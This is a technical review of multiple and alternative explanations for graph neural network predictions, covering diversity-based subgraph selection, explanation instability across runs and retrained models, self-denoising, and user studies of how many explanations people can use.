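| Subgraphs already selected | Gain in coverage | Gain in distances | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

A submodular score would never show such rising gains. In *Max-Sum Diversification, Monotone Submodular Functions and Dynamic Updates*, Borodin, Jain and colleagues (2012) had already pointed out that a sum of distances has the opposite property, supermodularity, so the standard guarantee does not apply to it.

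The rule for accepting subgraphs has a separate problem. When n subgraphs with a total score of D have been selected, DSX accepts another if its gain is at least

((1 + ε)/2 − D) / (k − n)

where ε is a small tolerance. This amounts to assuming that the best possible score is about 1. Sieve-Streaming does not know the best score in advance either, but as *OptMap* (2025) explains, it keeps several solutions, each based on a different guess. With DSX's single guess, the required gain becomes negative as soon as D exceeds (1 + ε)/2, and the algorithm then accepts any skyline subgraph until it has k of them.

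This can happen almost immediately, because peeling starts with nearly the whole neighbourhood. At w = 0.5, a first subgraph that covers every node already scores 0.5. Suppose the next nine are at a distance of only 0.05 from it and from one another. DSX accepts all ten, for a total score of 1.63. If ten later subgraphs also cover every node but are 0.5 apart, they would score 11.75, so DSX has achieved only 14 percent of the best score. In the printed pseudocode, DSX continues to examine subgraphs after selecting ten, so the guarantee should apply to the later ones. According to the main text, however, DSX stops at k subgraphs, so it would never reach the better ten.

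Borodin and colleagues prove a guarantee for a different algorithm, which adds items greedily but counts only half of each item's gain in coverage when choosing the next one. It achieves at least half of the best score if the distances obey the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Cosine distance violates this inequality. For vectors at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the direct distance from the first to the last is 1, but the two steps through the middle add up to only 0.59.

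*Max-Sum Diversification, Monotone Submodular Functions and Semi-metric Spaces* (Abbasi Zadeh and Ghadiri, 2015) extends the proof to distances that violate the triangle inequality by at most a factor c. The guarantee then falls from 1/2 to 1/(2c) of the best score. For cosine distance, c is at most 2, so the greedy algorithm achieves at least a quarter of the best score. Using the angle as the distance would restore the guarantee of a half. Unlike DSX, this algorithm needs the complete list of candidates before it starts, and its guarantee doesn't cover subgraphs that the search missed.

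### How skyline explanations compare

Qiu and colleagues compared their methods with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, CF² and MOExp. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer each return one subgraph, and CF² combines sufficiency and necessity in a single score. The main tests used graph convolutional networks and k = 10. On Cora, the average of the three quality measures for skyline explanations was 1.34 times that of GNNExplainer, 1.51 times that of PGExplainer, 1.79 times that of MOExp and 2.81 times that of CF². The peeling method was also about 2 to 10 times as fast on average.

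The comparison favours the skyline methods because it scores them on the same measures they use to select subgraphs. Another test measures how close each explainer comes to the best subgraphs found by any of them, and getting close is easier with ten attempts than with one. However, the skyline methods still led on Cora when k was 1, so the number of attempts does not explain the whole advantage.

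The evidence for graph attention networks comes only from Cora. With a three-layer network and k = 10, the skyline methods again had higher average quality and shorter running times than the other explainers. Qiu and colleagues show these results in charts without giving the values. They did not test whether the ten subgraphs were separate reasons for the prediction.

They report that MOExp returned about 200 subgraphs, too many for a person to inspect, and that users cannot limit the number. But the published version of MOExp returns only one. It ranks all candidates once by simulatability and once by counterfactual relevance, adds the two ranks, and picks the candidate with the lowest sum. Liu and colleagues prove that no other candidate dominates this one. The 200 subgraphs are probably all the undominated candidates, before MOExp picks one.

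Liu and colleagues did not show the full set because many of its members do well on one measure and badly on the other. In their study, ten people each rated ten explanations and were less willing to accept those with low simulatability. High counterfactual relevance helped mainly when simulatability was also high.

The clearest example of varied skyline explanations comes from a network of computer products that customers buy together. A graph convolutional network labelled one product "PC Gaming". GNNExplainer linked it only to components. DSX returned two subgraphs, one linking the product to components and monitors and the other linking it to laptop accessories. Either subgraph alone was enough for the model to predict the label. Qiu and colleagues interpret the first as a sign of gamers who want fast monitors and the second as a sign of a gaming laptop that needs frequent maintenance.

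The real reason may not be either subgraph, though. Both contain the product itself, whose features come from its customer reviews. If these features are enough for the label, any subgraph around the product could pass the test. Running the model on the product alone would check this. If the label disappeared, removing each subgraph separately and then both together could show whether they provide redundant evidence. The paper doesn't report either of these checks.

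### What diversity scores do not measure

Two explanations with no nodes in common can still reflect the same mechanism. For example, the two nitro groups in dinitrobenzene are separate but symmetric copies. Node2Vec can place them far apart because its embeddings depend on a node's position in the graph, not on the model being explained. Embeddings from that model would be the same for both groups, so the distance between them would be zero.

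Conversely, explanations that give different reasons can overlap heavily. Suppose a carbon ring carries both an NH₂ group and an NO₂ group, the two reasons for mutagenicity accepted in GraphXAI. If each explanation consists of the ring and one of the groups, the two share six of the ten non-hydrogen atoms they cover together. Two separate copies of the same nitro-substituted ring would score better under a rule that minimises overlap, even though they show the same reason twice.

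Explanations can also make different trade-offs between quality measures while describing the same cause. A motif and the same motif with one extra bond can both be on the skyline if the extra bond raises fidelity+ slightly and lowers sparsity. A reader would see these as two separate explanations. In the A-or-B example, the skyline had 17 members but left out the only real alternative to A.

Even a large effect does not prove causation. Liu and colleagues warn that the part whose removal changes a prediction may not be "the cause", because message passing creates confounders (factors that affect both the supposed cause and the outcome). For example, the target node's own features influence its neighbours' vectors and, through a separate path, the target's final vector.

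## Explanations that differ between runs and between equally good models

Two different subgraphs for the same prediction may be alternative explanations, each sufficient for the same trained model to make that prediction. But they can also differ because the explainer starts from random values, because they come from two separately trained models, or because someone ran a self-explaining network again on its own explanation. Presenting explanations from several runs as separate reasons risks mistaking these differences for alternatives.

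### One model, several runs of the explainer

GNNExplainer starts from random mask values, so it can produce different masks for the same model. In *GNNX-BENCH*, Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) measured how much these masks differ by running each explainer three times on one trained graph convolutional network and keeping ten edges each time. The overlap between two runs is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two sets of ten edges with seven in common have an overlap of 7/13, or 0.54.

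GNNExplainer's reported overlap was around 0.5, but it varied widely between datasets. RCExplainer, which looks for edges whose selection withstands small changes to the graph, was much more stable. The table gives the average over the three pairs of runs and also compares explanations of the convolutional network with those of a graph attention network trained for the same task. The chance column roughly estimates the overlap between two random sets of ten edges in a graph of average size.

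| Dataset | Chance | GNNExplainer, reruns | GNNExplainer, other network | RCExplainer, reruns | RCExplainer, other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| PROTEINS | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| MUTAG | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| IMDB-B (actor networks) | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| AIDS | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
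| NCI1 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.49 |

The values for AIDS are high partly because its molecules are small, with about 16 bonds on average. With GNNExplainer, the overlap after switching to the attention network is hardly lower than after a simple rerun, so its explanations are of little help in judging whether the two networks use different evidence. With RCExplainer, the same switch lowers the overlap on PROTEINS from 0.88 to 0.37, which suggests that the networks do use different evidence.

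The quality of GNNExplainer's explanations stayed about the same between runs, and Kosan and colleagues conclude that several explanations of similar quality exist. The model may still have only one reason for its prediction. Suppose one motif with three bonds determines the class. Two ten-bond explanations can each contain this motif plus seven irrelevant bonds that the other lacks. They are equally sufficient, but they share only 3 of 17 distinct bonds, an overlap of 0.18.

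Kosan and colleagues also deleted the explanations from the graphs and trained a new network on what remained. The new network could perform about as well as the original, so the data contain further evidence for the labels. But the original network may not use that evidence, because the new one had to learn without the deleted edges.

### Explanation multiplicity in SHAP

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, study the same problem for SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values by sampling. They define explanation multiplicity as the existence of several internally valid but substantially different explanations for one input. Formally, it is present if

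Pr[ δ(φ, φ′) > τ ] ≥ α

where φ and φ′ are explanations from two independent runs, δ measures their disagreement, τ is a threshold and α is the required frequency. Five runs give ten pairs. If four of the ten exceed the threshold, the estimated probability is 0.4, which counts as multiplicity for α = 0.25 but not for α = 0.5. They set τ by simulating how much randomly perturbed rankings disagree.

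Explanations can differ between runs because the model was retrained or because the explainer was rerun. Hwang and colleagues compared these two sources of variation by using separate random seeds for training and for the explainer, and changing one at a time. They tested tabular data, not graphs. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on small datasets, such as one with 392 diabetes records, and the explainer caused more on large ones. For one neural network trained on 45,000 credit records, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9 percent of pairs of explainer runs. The numerical distance between explanations almost never exceeded its threshold on the same data, so reporting only this distance would have hidden the disagreement over the top feature.

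For a given model, input and way of filling in missing features, the exact Shapley values are unique. With these fixed, differences between SHAP runs are estimation errors, even if they look like alternative explanations. In the earlier molecule where either motif A or motif B is enough, both motifs have an exact value of 0.45. One run might estimate 0.46 for A and 0.44 for B, and the next might reverse them. The top-ranked motif would then change from A to B, but the same could happen in a model that needs both motifs.

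A more stable estimate can also be further from the intended one. Summarising the reference data into clusters made SHAP's results vary much less between runs. But on the credit data, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full reference data by more than the threshold in 78 to 90 percent of comparisons.

### Equally good models with different explanations

Retraining changes the model itself. The Rashomon set contains the models trained for one task whose performance is nearly as good as the best. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, write it as

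R = { f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

where L(f) is a model's error on data not used for training, L* is the lowest error among the models, and ε is the tolerance. If the best model is 90 percent accurate and ε is 0.02, every model with at least 88 percent accuracy belongs to the set.

Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks on tabular and image data, varying only the starting weights, only the order of the training data, or only dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). On the tabular data, varying the starting weights usually produced the smallest Rashomon sets (sets of about equally good models) but the least overlap between the models' most important features. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much their explanations differ. The researchers compared explanations only when two models predicted the same class, and they caution that different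 feature scores do not prove the models work by different mechanisms.

*Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) studied graph networks that predict a car's action, such as steering left at normal speed, from driving scenes. Each graph covers five video frames, with road users and other objects as nodes and their relative positions and movements on the edges. Of 116 trained networks, 32 reached at least 95 percent of the best one's validation performance. The study used 2,131 scenes in which people had marked the relevant objects, and compared how 45 features ranked in importance across the networks.

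The first measure of agreement is Fleiss' kappa. Each network labels its k highest-ranked features as important and the rest as unimportant, and then

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is how often two networks give a feature the same label, and Pₑ is how often they would do so by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. The second measure, Kendall's W, uses the complete rankings:

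W = 12S / ( m²(n³ − n) )

Here m networks rank n features, and S is the sum of squared differences between each feature's total rank and the average total. If three networks rank three features 1-2-3, 1-2-3 and 1-3-2, the totals are 3, 7 and 8. S is then 14 and W is 0.78, compared with 1 for identical rankings.

Kappa was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the most influential features and fell as k increased. W averaged 0.07 over all predictions and 0.14 over correct ones. For a set of 100 decision-tree models, W was 0.32 and 0.40, respectively.

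The version of kappa that Spieker and colleagues use overstates the agreement on the top features, which they find reassuring. It assumes that a random label is equally likely to be "important" or "unimportant", so Pₑ is 0.5. But at k = 1, each network labels 44 of the 45 features unimportant. Two networks that pick their top feature at random would agree on about 96 percent of the labels, for a kappa of 0.91. Random choices would give 0.60 at k = 5 and 0.01 at k = 20. Values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the top few features are therefore no evidence of agreement.

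W should also be compared with its chance level, which is 1/32, or 0.03, for 32 random rankings. The observed 0.07 is only slightly higher and corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.04 between pairs of networks. W rises to 0.14 when only the networks that predicted correctly are compared, but this may not reflect better agreement, because having fewer networks in a scene raises the chance level. With seven networks, chance alone gives an average W of 0.14, and with one network, W is always 1.

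These results show that networks with similar performance can rank features very differently, but not whether the rankings reflect genuine alternatives. Spieker and colleagues mention a scene in which a car could stop for either a pedestrian or a ball rolling into the street, but they could not separate such cases from misleading correlations in the training data. They suggest removing the objects already identified as relevant and testing again.

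### Attention networks with perfect accuracy

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) provide more direct evidence about graph attention networks in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*. They trained networks, including GATv2, to distinguish two kinds of random graph with 300 nodes. One kind places links at random, and the other adds nodes that tend to connect to nodes with many links. The inputs were each node's degree (its number of links), its neighbours' average degree and two other structural measures. All the networks classified every graph correctly.

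GNNExplainer's importance scores changed with the type of network, the number of layers, the size of the node vectors and the random seed. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov expected degree to matter most because the two kinds of graph differ mainly in their degree distributions, but it often did not.

The difference may not be an error in GNNExplainer, because different seeds may have led the networks to different but equally good rules. One of the other inputs was the core number, the largest k for which a node belongs to a subgraph in which every node has at least k links. In the second kind of graph, where each new node adds three links, nearly every node has a core number of 3. Core numbers vary more in the first kind, so a network could classify the graphs from them and ignore degree. Retraining or testing the networks without each input would help to separate differences between their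 rules from errors in GNNExplainer.

### Redundancy in self-explaining networks

*Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* attributes the differences between self-explaining networks trained from different seeds to weak limits on explanation size. These limits allow irrelevant edges into the explanations, and different models can include different ones. "Redundancy" here means these surplus edges, not spare evidence such as motif B in a molecule that also contains A.

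The proposed remedy is an explanation ensemble, which combines the explanations of several independently trained models and treats edges on which they disagree as unreliable. An ensemble of five models takes about five times as much computation as a single model.

### Running a network on its own explanation

A single self-explaining network can also give inconsistent explanations, which is called self-inconsistency. The network first computes a mask for the whole graph. If someone applies this mask to the graph and runs the network again, the second mask may drop edges from the first or add new ones.

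Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, connect the consistency of explanations with faithfulness, by which they mean that the explanation alone gives the same prediction as the whole graph. They argue that a faithful network, given only its explanation, should also select that explanation again. So after ordinary training, they freeze the part that computes the node vectors and fine-tune the rest with an extra loss, the absolute difference between the first and second explanations. They report that the unstable scores were mostly on unimportant edges, and that fine-tuning made explanations more consistent across five separately trained models.

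Equal predictions are not enough to support the argument. Suppose the first explanation contains motif A and one irrelevant bond, and the second contains only A. Both give the same output, so the first is faithful in this sense, but the network is self-inconsistent. A network that always selects A when it is present is perfectly self-consistent, even if its explanations never show that B would also be enough.

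*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* attributes the changes to message passing. The first mask weakens the messages along low-scoring edges, which changes the vectors of nearby nodes. The network computes its edge scores from those vectors, so the scores can change even though its parameters stay the same.

The paper proposes that edges fall into three groups. Some have a stable signal that makes their score high, others have one that makes it low, and the scores of the remaining, context-driven edges depend mostly on their surroundings. In supporting tests on BA2Motifs, an edge's score tended to change more when its neighbours' scores did. With a moderate size penalty, this link was stronger for unimportant edges. With the strongest penalty, important edges became at least as sensitive as unimportant ones, and accuracy fell from about 95 percent or more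 to 81 percent. The three groups remain a hypothesis because the correlations do not show which group an edge belongs to.

### Self-denoising

The same paper uses the instability to correct the mask. Its method, self-denoising, runs the network a second time and lowers the score of every edge that changed:

new score = max( 0, (1 − η |m₁ − m₂|) × m₁ )

Here m₁ and m₂ are the edge's scores in the first and second pass, and η controls the strength of the correction. The example uses η = 1.

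| Edge | First pass | Second pass | Change | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the motif | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Irrelevant, score falls | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Irrelevant, score rises | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

The first mask ranks an irrelevant edge above the motif, and the correction reverses their order for any η above 0.23. A very large η can change the prediction because the corrected mask no longer resembles those the network saw in training. To choose η, the researchers briefly retrain only the final classifier on the corrected explanations and compare its accuracy on validation data.

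Self-denoising improved the match with known explanations in all 16 combinations of four network designs and four datasets. For the attention-based design, the AUC on a benzene dataset rose from 83.5 to 87.4 percent. The paper labels this design GAT, but its main results use layers from a graph isomorphism network, so they are not a test of GATv2. Fidelity− sometimes got worse. The extra pass adds only 4 to 6 percent more computation, and combining self-denoising with an explanation ensemble worked better than the ensemble alone.

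The correction could also hide a real alternative explanation. If the first mask gives both A and B a score of 0.8 and the second lowers B to 0.3, self-denoising with η = 1 halves B's score to 0.4, even though B may still be enough for the prediction. A change in score is a reason to test an edge, but it doesn't prove that the edge is irrelevant.

*Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) repeatedly applies a network to its own explanations to refine them. It reports more accurate classification, especially when the training data contain strong misleading correlations.

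### A test for real alternatives

Finding out whether different explanations are real alternatives requires testing them all on the same model. The following procedure combines tests that researchers have mostly used separately.

1. Freeze one trained model, with dropout switched off. Collect candidates from repeated explainer runs, retrained models, second passes and searches.
2. Run the frozen model on each candidate alone. If the prediction stays the same, remove any bonds it does not need. Test random subgraphs of the same size too, because the model may predict this class by default.
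3. Remove each remaining candidate from the full graph, first separately and then together.
4. Compare the differences between models with the differences between reruns on one model.

Suppose a molecule contains motifs A, B and C. The frozen model needs either A or B, while a retrained model has learned to use C.

| Candidate | Source | Output alone | Output without it | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
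| A and one extra bond | First run | 0.95 | 0.95 | Reduces to A |
| A and a different extra bond | Second run | 0.95 | 0.95 | Same reason as the first run |
| B | Third run | 0.95 | 0.95 | Alternative to A |
| C | Retrained model | 0.05 | 0.95 | Not sufficient for the frozen model |

Removing A and B together lowers the output to 0.05, which confirms that they provide redundant evidence. The four candidates therefore contain two explanations of the frozen model. C may explain the retrained model well, but it does not explain the frozen one. A diversity score could not make these distinctions, because extra bonds and unused motifs also make subgraphs differ.

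For a self-explaining network, the first and second masks are two more candidate explanations. If both reduce to the same motif, the difference between them was noise. The sufficiency test can still reject a good explanation if the isolated subgraph differs too much from the training data, so a candidate that fails is worth testing again with parts of the original graph added back.

The last step also prevents readers from mistaking variation between runs for a difference between networks. In Kosan and colleagues' results for Mutagenicity, GNNExplainer's overlap was 0.43 between the convolutional and attention networks. On its own, this would look like strong evidence that the two networks use different bonds, but the overlap between reruns was only 0.47.

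### Averaging explanations or keeping them separate

Averaging is useful when the runs estimate the same thing. If five models all give a motif a score of 0.9 and each also gives 0.9 to a different irrelevant edge, the motif's average stays at 0.9 while each irrelevant edge drops to 0.18. Averaging SHAP runs on one model also reduces sampling error, because the runs all estimate the same values.

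With real alternatives, the average may describe none of them. Suppose one run highlights A and another highlights B.

| Bonds | First mask | Second mask | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bonds of A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Three bonds of B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All other bonds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping only bonds with scores above 0.5 leaves no bonds. Keeping the top three means choosing arbitrarily among six tied bonds, which could give two from A and one from B. Neither motif would then be complete, so the output would be 0.05, although both original masks gave 0.95. Keeping all six bonds preserves the prediction but makes it look as if the model might need both motifs.

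Averaging the masks and applying a threshold can also remove an explanation that appears in fewer runs. If six of ten runs highlight A and four highlight B, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, and a threshold of 0.5 removes B. An irrelevant bond that appears in four of the ten runs would also average 0.4. The separate masks distinguish that bond from B, because B's three bonds always appear together and are sufficient as a group.

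It is safer to group similar masks, average only within each group, and test each averaged mask on the frozen model. A group's frequency measures how often the explainer finds that explanation, not how strongly the model relies on it.

Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of explanations over repeated runs instead of a single result. Spieker and colleagues suggest looking for a consensus across the Rashomon set and asking what reasons a good model could have for a prediction. Such a consensus can help someone studying the data, but a person affected by one model's decision needs that model's reasons, which a consensus of 32 models may leave out.

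## How many explanations a reader can use

A second explanation of a prediction may reveal a reason that the first left out, but it takes time to read and may only repeat the first with a few different bonds. How many to show depends on how much each one adds and on what the reader wants to do. Several user studies found that people understand a model better with more than one explanation. The benefit depends heavily on how the explanations are displayed, though, and one experiment that presented evidence for and against a prediction found no benefit.

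### A stopping rule

Suppose a search finds 100 sufficient sets of bonds for one prediction. Many of them are the same minimal sufficient explanation plus surplus bonds, so a single explanation can cover every set that contains it. Selecting explanations greedily by coverage might then give these results.

| Explanation | Sets newly accounted for | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 60% |
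| Second | 20% | 80% |
| Third | 8% | 88% |
| Fourth | 3% | 91% |

A simple rule is to stop when the next explanation would add less coverage than some minimum. Each explanation adds no more than the one before it, so all later ones would fall below the minimum too. With a minimum of 10 percent, the reader sees two explanations, and with 5 percent, three. Another rule is to stop when total coverage reaches a target. With a target of 90 percent, the reader sees all four explanations, although the fourth adds only a twentieth as much as the first and may take just as long to read.

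These shares do not measure how strongly the model relies on each explanation. In the 20-bond molecule, either motif A (three bonds) or motif B (four bonds) is enough. If the search found every sufficient set, A would account for 70 percent of them and B would add the other 30 percent, because there are more ways to add surplus bonds to a smaller motif.

Reducing every set to a minimal explanation before counting removes this bias, but the curve may then be flat. If any three of six motifs are enough, each of the 20 minimal explanations adds 5 percent, so none would be selected if each had to add at least 10 percent. A flat curve suggests that a short rule, such as "any three of these six motifs", would serve the reader better than a list.

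Where to stop also depends on the task. For someone checking whether a model uses the wrong evidence, the explanation that adds 3 percent could be the most important. The curve leaves out any sufficient set that the search missed.

### How many explanations an image has

The most detailed evidence on several explanations for one prediction comes from image classifiers. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of 50,000 photographs into 49 square patches and looked for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90 percent of the classifier's original confidence when the rest of the image was black. The classifier was VGGNet, a convolutional network without attention layers. About 80 percent of the images had an explanation of ten patches or fewer, at most about a fifth of the image.

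To count the explanations, they tried every combination of the ten patches that looked most important and ran beam searches that kept 3 or 15 candidates. The table shows their results for explanations with no patches in common. The last column is the average calculated from their percentages, excluding the 2 or 3 percent of images for which they list no number.

| Search | Reported average | Images with one | Images with two or more | Average implied by the percentages |
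|---|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations of ten patches | 1.56 | 87% | 11% | 1.13 |
| Beam of 3 | 1.72 | 84% | 13% | 1.15 |
| Beam of 15 | 1.87 | 79% | 18% | 1.23 |

The reported averages and percentages are inconsistent. The few remaining images could account for the difference only if they had about 20 explanations each, but a search limited to ten patches can find at most ten non-overlapping explanations. For the beam of 15, the paper also gives two as the most common number of explanations, even though 79 percent of the images have only one.

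The figures for explanations that may share one patch have the same problem. The reported averages are 3.16, 4.18 and 4.51, yet between 59 and 79 percent of the images have only one explanation. The average of 4.18 is for the beam of 3, which, as the paper describes it, can return at most three explanations. Averaging only over images with several explanations would not solve the problem, because the averages without overlap would then have to be at least 2.

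The paper does not explain the difference, so its summary of about two separate explanations per image is unreliable. If the percentages are correct, these searches could find only one explanation for most images, and several that do not overlap for between 11 and 18 percent. Those shares may be too low, because the wider beam found more. This would mean that readers often do not need a second explanation, but that a fixed limit of one would regularly leave something out.

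### Structured attention graphs

Shitole and colleagues warn that simply showing many explanations can overwhelm people. They propose the structured attention graph, a diagram that shows how several explanations relate to their smaller parts. ("Attention" here refers to maps of important image regions.) Three minimal sufficient explanations with little overlap appear at the top. The levels below show the same regions with one patch removed, then two, and so on, with the classifier's confidence for each version. A branch ends when the confidence falls below 40 percent.

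If an explanation has a confidence of 95 percent and removing one patch lowers this to 50 percent, the reader can see that the patch matters in combination with the others. A heatmap gives the patch a single score and does not show what happens without it.

To test the diagrams, Shitole and colleagues divided 60 engineering students into three groups. One group used structured attention graphs, another used single maps from Grad-CAM, and the third used single maps from I-GOS, another method for highlighting image regions. For each of ten photographs, the students compared two versions with different parts covered and predicted which one the classifier would more confidently assign to the original class. They answered first without an explanation and then with one.

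| Explanation | Average score out of 10 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Structured attention graph | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| I-GOS map | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Grad-CAM map | 5.3 | 1.0 |

Guessing would average 5, so the single maps barely helped with this task. Students with the graphs were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while the other groups were about equally confident either way. However, the graphs took longer to use.

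The task favoured the graphs because participants had to judge how covering parts of an image affects the classifier's confidence, and the graphs show that confidence for many partly covered images. Clicking on one of the two answers also highlighted the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. The single maps contained no such information, so the difference of more than three points cannot be attributed to the number of explanations alone.

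A further test with 40 new participants helps to separate these effects. One group saw the complete diagram but could not click on an answer to highlight the related parts. The other group could click but saw only the three explanations at the top, without the smaller versions below them. Both groups scored significantly lower than the students with the full design.

Without the clicking feature, people took longer but still did significantly better than those with single maps. Shitole and colleagues report no such comparison for the group that saw only the three separate explanations. Their results therefore support showing how explanations work and relate to one another much more than they support simply placing three highlights side by side. Shitole and colleagues chose three explanations to provide variety without overwhelming people and did not test other numbers, so the results don't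 show that three is the best number.

The results may not carry over to molecules. Most people can recognise a bird's head or wing in a photograph, but recognising a chemical group takes training. Removing atoms can also produce an implausible molecule, and message passing can bring information into a highlighted atom from other parts of the molecule. The study shows that people can use several explanations to predict how a model will behave, which is different from judging whether its prediction is correct.

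The design could still be useful for graph networks. For the molecule with motifs A and B, a diagram could show an output of 0.95 for either motif alone and 0.05 when one of that motif's bonds is missing. It should also show the output for the whole molecule without A, without B and without both, because the original design only breaks down each explanation separately. Readers could then see from those three outputs that the motifs are redundant evidence.

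### Several ways to change a decision

*Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users* tests several explanations more directly, by comparing one counterfactual example with several in a laboratory experiment. A counterfactual example is a slightly changed input that receives a different prediction. For a rejected loan application, one example might have a higher income and another a smaller loan. The 112 participants had no special knowledge of finance or machine learning.

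People who saw several examples scored higher on an objective test of how well they understood the decision, and they were more satisfied with the explanation. Because several examples might provide too much information, the researchers also designed features to help people compare them. Participants' written answers suggested that these features improved understanding, but this is weaker evidence than the statistical result for several examples.

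Counterfactual examples show changes that are enough to reverse a prediction. Having several is useful to a loan applicant, or to a chemist who wants to change a prediction by modifying a molecule, because some changes are easier to make than others. Alternative sufficient explanations instead show parts of the input that are enough to preserve the prediction.

### Paths between drugs and diseases

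Few studies have tested graph explanations on people. *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2024) found only two papers on helping people understand them. One is about DrugExplorer, a tool for finding new uses for existing drugs. Its graph network predicts links between drugs and diseases in a large network of medical knowledge. Each explanation is a path through that network, such as one from a drug to a protein it acts on, then to a disease associated with that protein. A prediction can have many such paths.

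In *Extending the Nested Model for User-Centric XAI*, Wang, Huang and colleagues asked 12 medical professionals to judge 16 of the network's predictions, of which 12 were correct. Each person judged four predictions with separate paths, four with a subgraph, four with a list of important neighbouring nodes, and four with no explanation. The same algorithm produced all the explanations, so they differed mainly in how they were presented.

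| Display | Correct judgements | Confidence (1 to 5) | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | 79% | 3.5 | 58 |
| Subgraph | 67% | 3.2 | 92 |
| Nodes | 54% | 2.7 | 93 |
| No explanation | 54% | 2.4 | 18 |

Paths led to significantly more accurate judgements than nodes or no explanation. They were also faster to use than subgraphs, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. Nodes and subgraphs took about five times as long as having no explanation and did not significantly improve accuracy or confidence.

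Even the 79 percent accuracy with paths is only slightly better than the 75 percent someone would have scored by accepting every prediction, since 12 of the 16 were correct. Each display also had only 48 judgements, so 79 percent means 38 correct judgements.

The experiment suggests that experts find a set of separate paths easier to use than a subgraph in which they have to find the paths themselves. It did not compare one path with several. One participant initially preferred the subgraphs but, after judging the predictions, said that the paths gave the same information more clearly, so first impressions are a poor basis for choosing a display.

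Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024) report in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* that path explanations raised accuracy by 46 percent and confidence by 49 percent. These relative increases match the changes in the table, from 54 to 79 percent and from 2.4 to 3.5. The numbers of participants and predictions are also the same, and the two papers share several researchers. The papers almost certainly describe the same experiment, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

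*GraphXAIN* (2024) reports another small study, in which 20 machine learning researchers and practitioners compared a written explanation of a graph network with a display of a subgraph and a list of important features. They rated the written explanation 3.6 for confidence and the display 3.0, but the difference was not statistically significant. These ratings do not show whether the participants understood the model better.

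### Evidence for and against

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) recommends that a system show the evidence for and against each possible answer, instead of several reasons for one answer. In this approach, called evaluative AI, the user decides which possibilities to examine, and the system does not have to recommend an answer. Two experiments on evaluative AI had different results.

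*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 302 people estimated whether houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price levels, also without a prediction. Each person judged 12 houses, which the researchers had chosen so that the model was wrong about half of them.

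The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated probabilities and the correct answers. Lower scores are better. Over-reliance is how often people agreed with the model when it was wrong, and under-reliance is how often they disagreed when it was right.

| What people saw | Brier score | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 0.29 | 74% | 18% |
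| Evidence only | 0.30 | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for all three prices | 0.27 | 53% | 24% |

People who saw the evidence for all three prices had significantly better Brier scores than either of the other groups. They were not significantly slower, and all groups took about 18 minutes. In a separate study, 95 people explained their choices in writing. Some noticed that two prices had similarly strong evidence and that the model was therefore uncertain. But for one house, the evidence strongly favoured the wrong price, and everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose that wrong price.

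The benefit probably depends on how often the model is wrong. Compared with showing the prediction alone, showing all the evidence reduced over-reliance (accepting wrong predictions) by 21 percentage points and raised under-reliance (rejecting correct ones) by 7. If these effects stayed the same, they would balance when the model was wrong about 24 percent of the time. With a more accurate model, showing all the evidence would cause more mistakes than it prevented.

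Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no improvement. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany used 20 characteristics, such as age and education, to estimate the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. More accurate estimates earned a bonus of up to £6. The evidence came from SHAP values, shown as bar charts and in words.

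| What people saw | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.200 | 41 |
| Prediction | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Prediction and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant (p = 0.154), and the groups reported similar mental effort. The three groups with evidence were significantly slower than the others. Always answering 50 percent would give a score of 0.25, and the model scored 0.178. The model was only slightly better than people without help, which left little room for improvement. Each person gave four estimates, which also made the measure noisy, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

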